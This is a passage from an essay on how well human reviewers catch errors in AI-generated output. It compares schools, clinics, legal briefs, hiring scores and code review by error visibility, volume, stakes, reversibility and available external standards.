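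This works only if serious faults are easy to see. If she misses both serious faults and catches six minor ones, she has still found 6 of 22 but prevented only 5 percent of the harm. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages were closer to this case. Most missed the child's diabetic emergency, perhaps because the draft replied sensibly to the wrong problem.

These replies justify keeping a reviewer, and they are compatible with most of what Green and Elish argue. The remaining disagreement is about how much an institution may rely on the reviewer before anyone has tested which errors she catches.

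### How far the findings from schools carry over

Other professions use the same kinds of AI under different conditions. Five of these conditions affect whether results from schools are a good guide:

| AI output | Can one output reveal the error? | Volume per reviewer | Stakes | Can someone undo the harm? | External standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet | Usually, if she works through it | Low | A confused class | Yes, at the next lesson | Textbook or syllabus |
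| Mark that counts | Often, if she re-marks the answer | Dozens at once | A grade or a place on a course | On appeal, if the student notices | Rubric |
| Reply to a patient | Often, with the patient's record | High on busy days | Possibly severe illness | Not always | Medical guidelines |
| Citation in a legal brief | Yes, by looking it up | Low | A fine or a lost case | Often, before judgment | Legal database |
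| Score for a job applicant | Wrong facts, but seldom bias | Often hundreds | A lost job | Rarely | None that is clearly correct |

Whether careful review can work at all depends on how visible the errors are and what external standard the reviewer can check against. A hiring score resembles the AI behaviour plans because a manager cannot tell from one applicant's score that the software marks down a whole group. To detect this, the employer needs someone to compare scores across many applicants.

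The amount of material affects whether reviewers check it carefully. The managers in the ICO's case study could have read every application, just as a teacher could reread every script, but both have reason to concentrate on a few when there are many. This finding probably applies widely, because it depends on how much time the reviewer has and hardly at all on her profession.

People tend to check more when more is at stake, as they did in the maze experiment with its 50-cent bonus, so a surgeon may review AI output more carefully than a teacher reviews a worksheet. But higher stakes also make each missed error worse. If an AI makes a serious mistake in 10 of 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch half of them, five get through. That might mean five confusing lessons in a school or, in a clinic, five patients who do not get urgent care.

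Reversibility matters for a similar reason. A teacher who misses an error in a worksheet can correct it when a student objects, so the class acts as a second check. If a company's AI agent sends money to the wrong account, the company may be unable to get it back. When the harm can't be undone, reviewers have to catch errors before the agent acts, and a catch rate that is tolerable for worksheets would be far too low.

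Failures on easy tasks are therefore better evidence about harder tasks than successes are. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers next to the mark, and they still left about half of the error in place. There is little reason to expect reviewers with a harder task and no such list to do better, unless stronger incentives or more time compensate. The good results of the English lesson-planning trials are weaker evidence about other settings, because those teachers used AI lightly, most of the science teachers were specialists, and a weak lesson did little lasting harm.

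Some fields offer better conditions for oversight than schools do. A programmer reviewing AI-written code can run automated tests, which apply an external standard in seconds and are no less reliable at high volume, and then spend her time on the failures. But the tests cover only the problems somebody thought to test for, so she still has to look for others.
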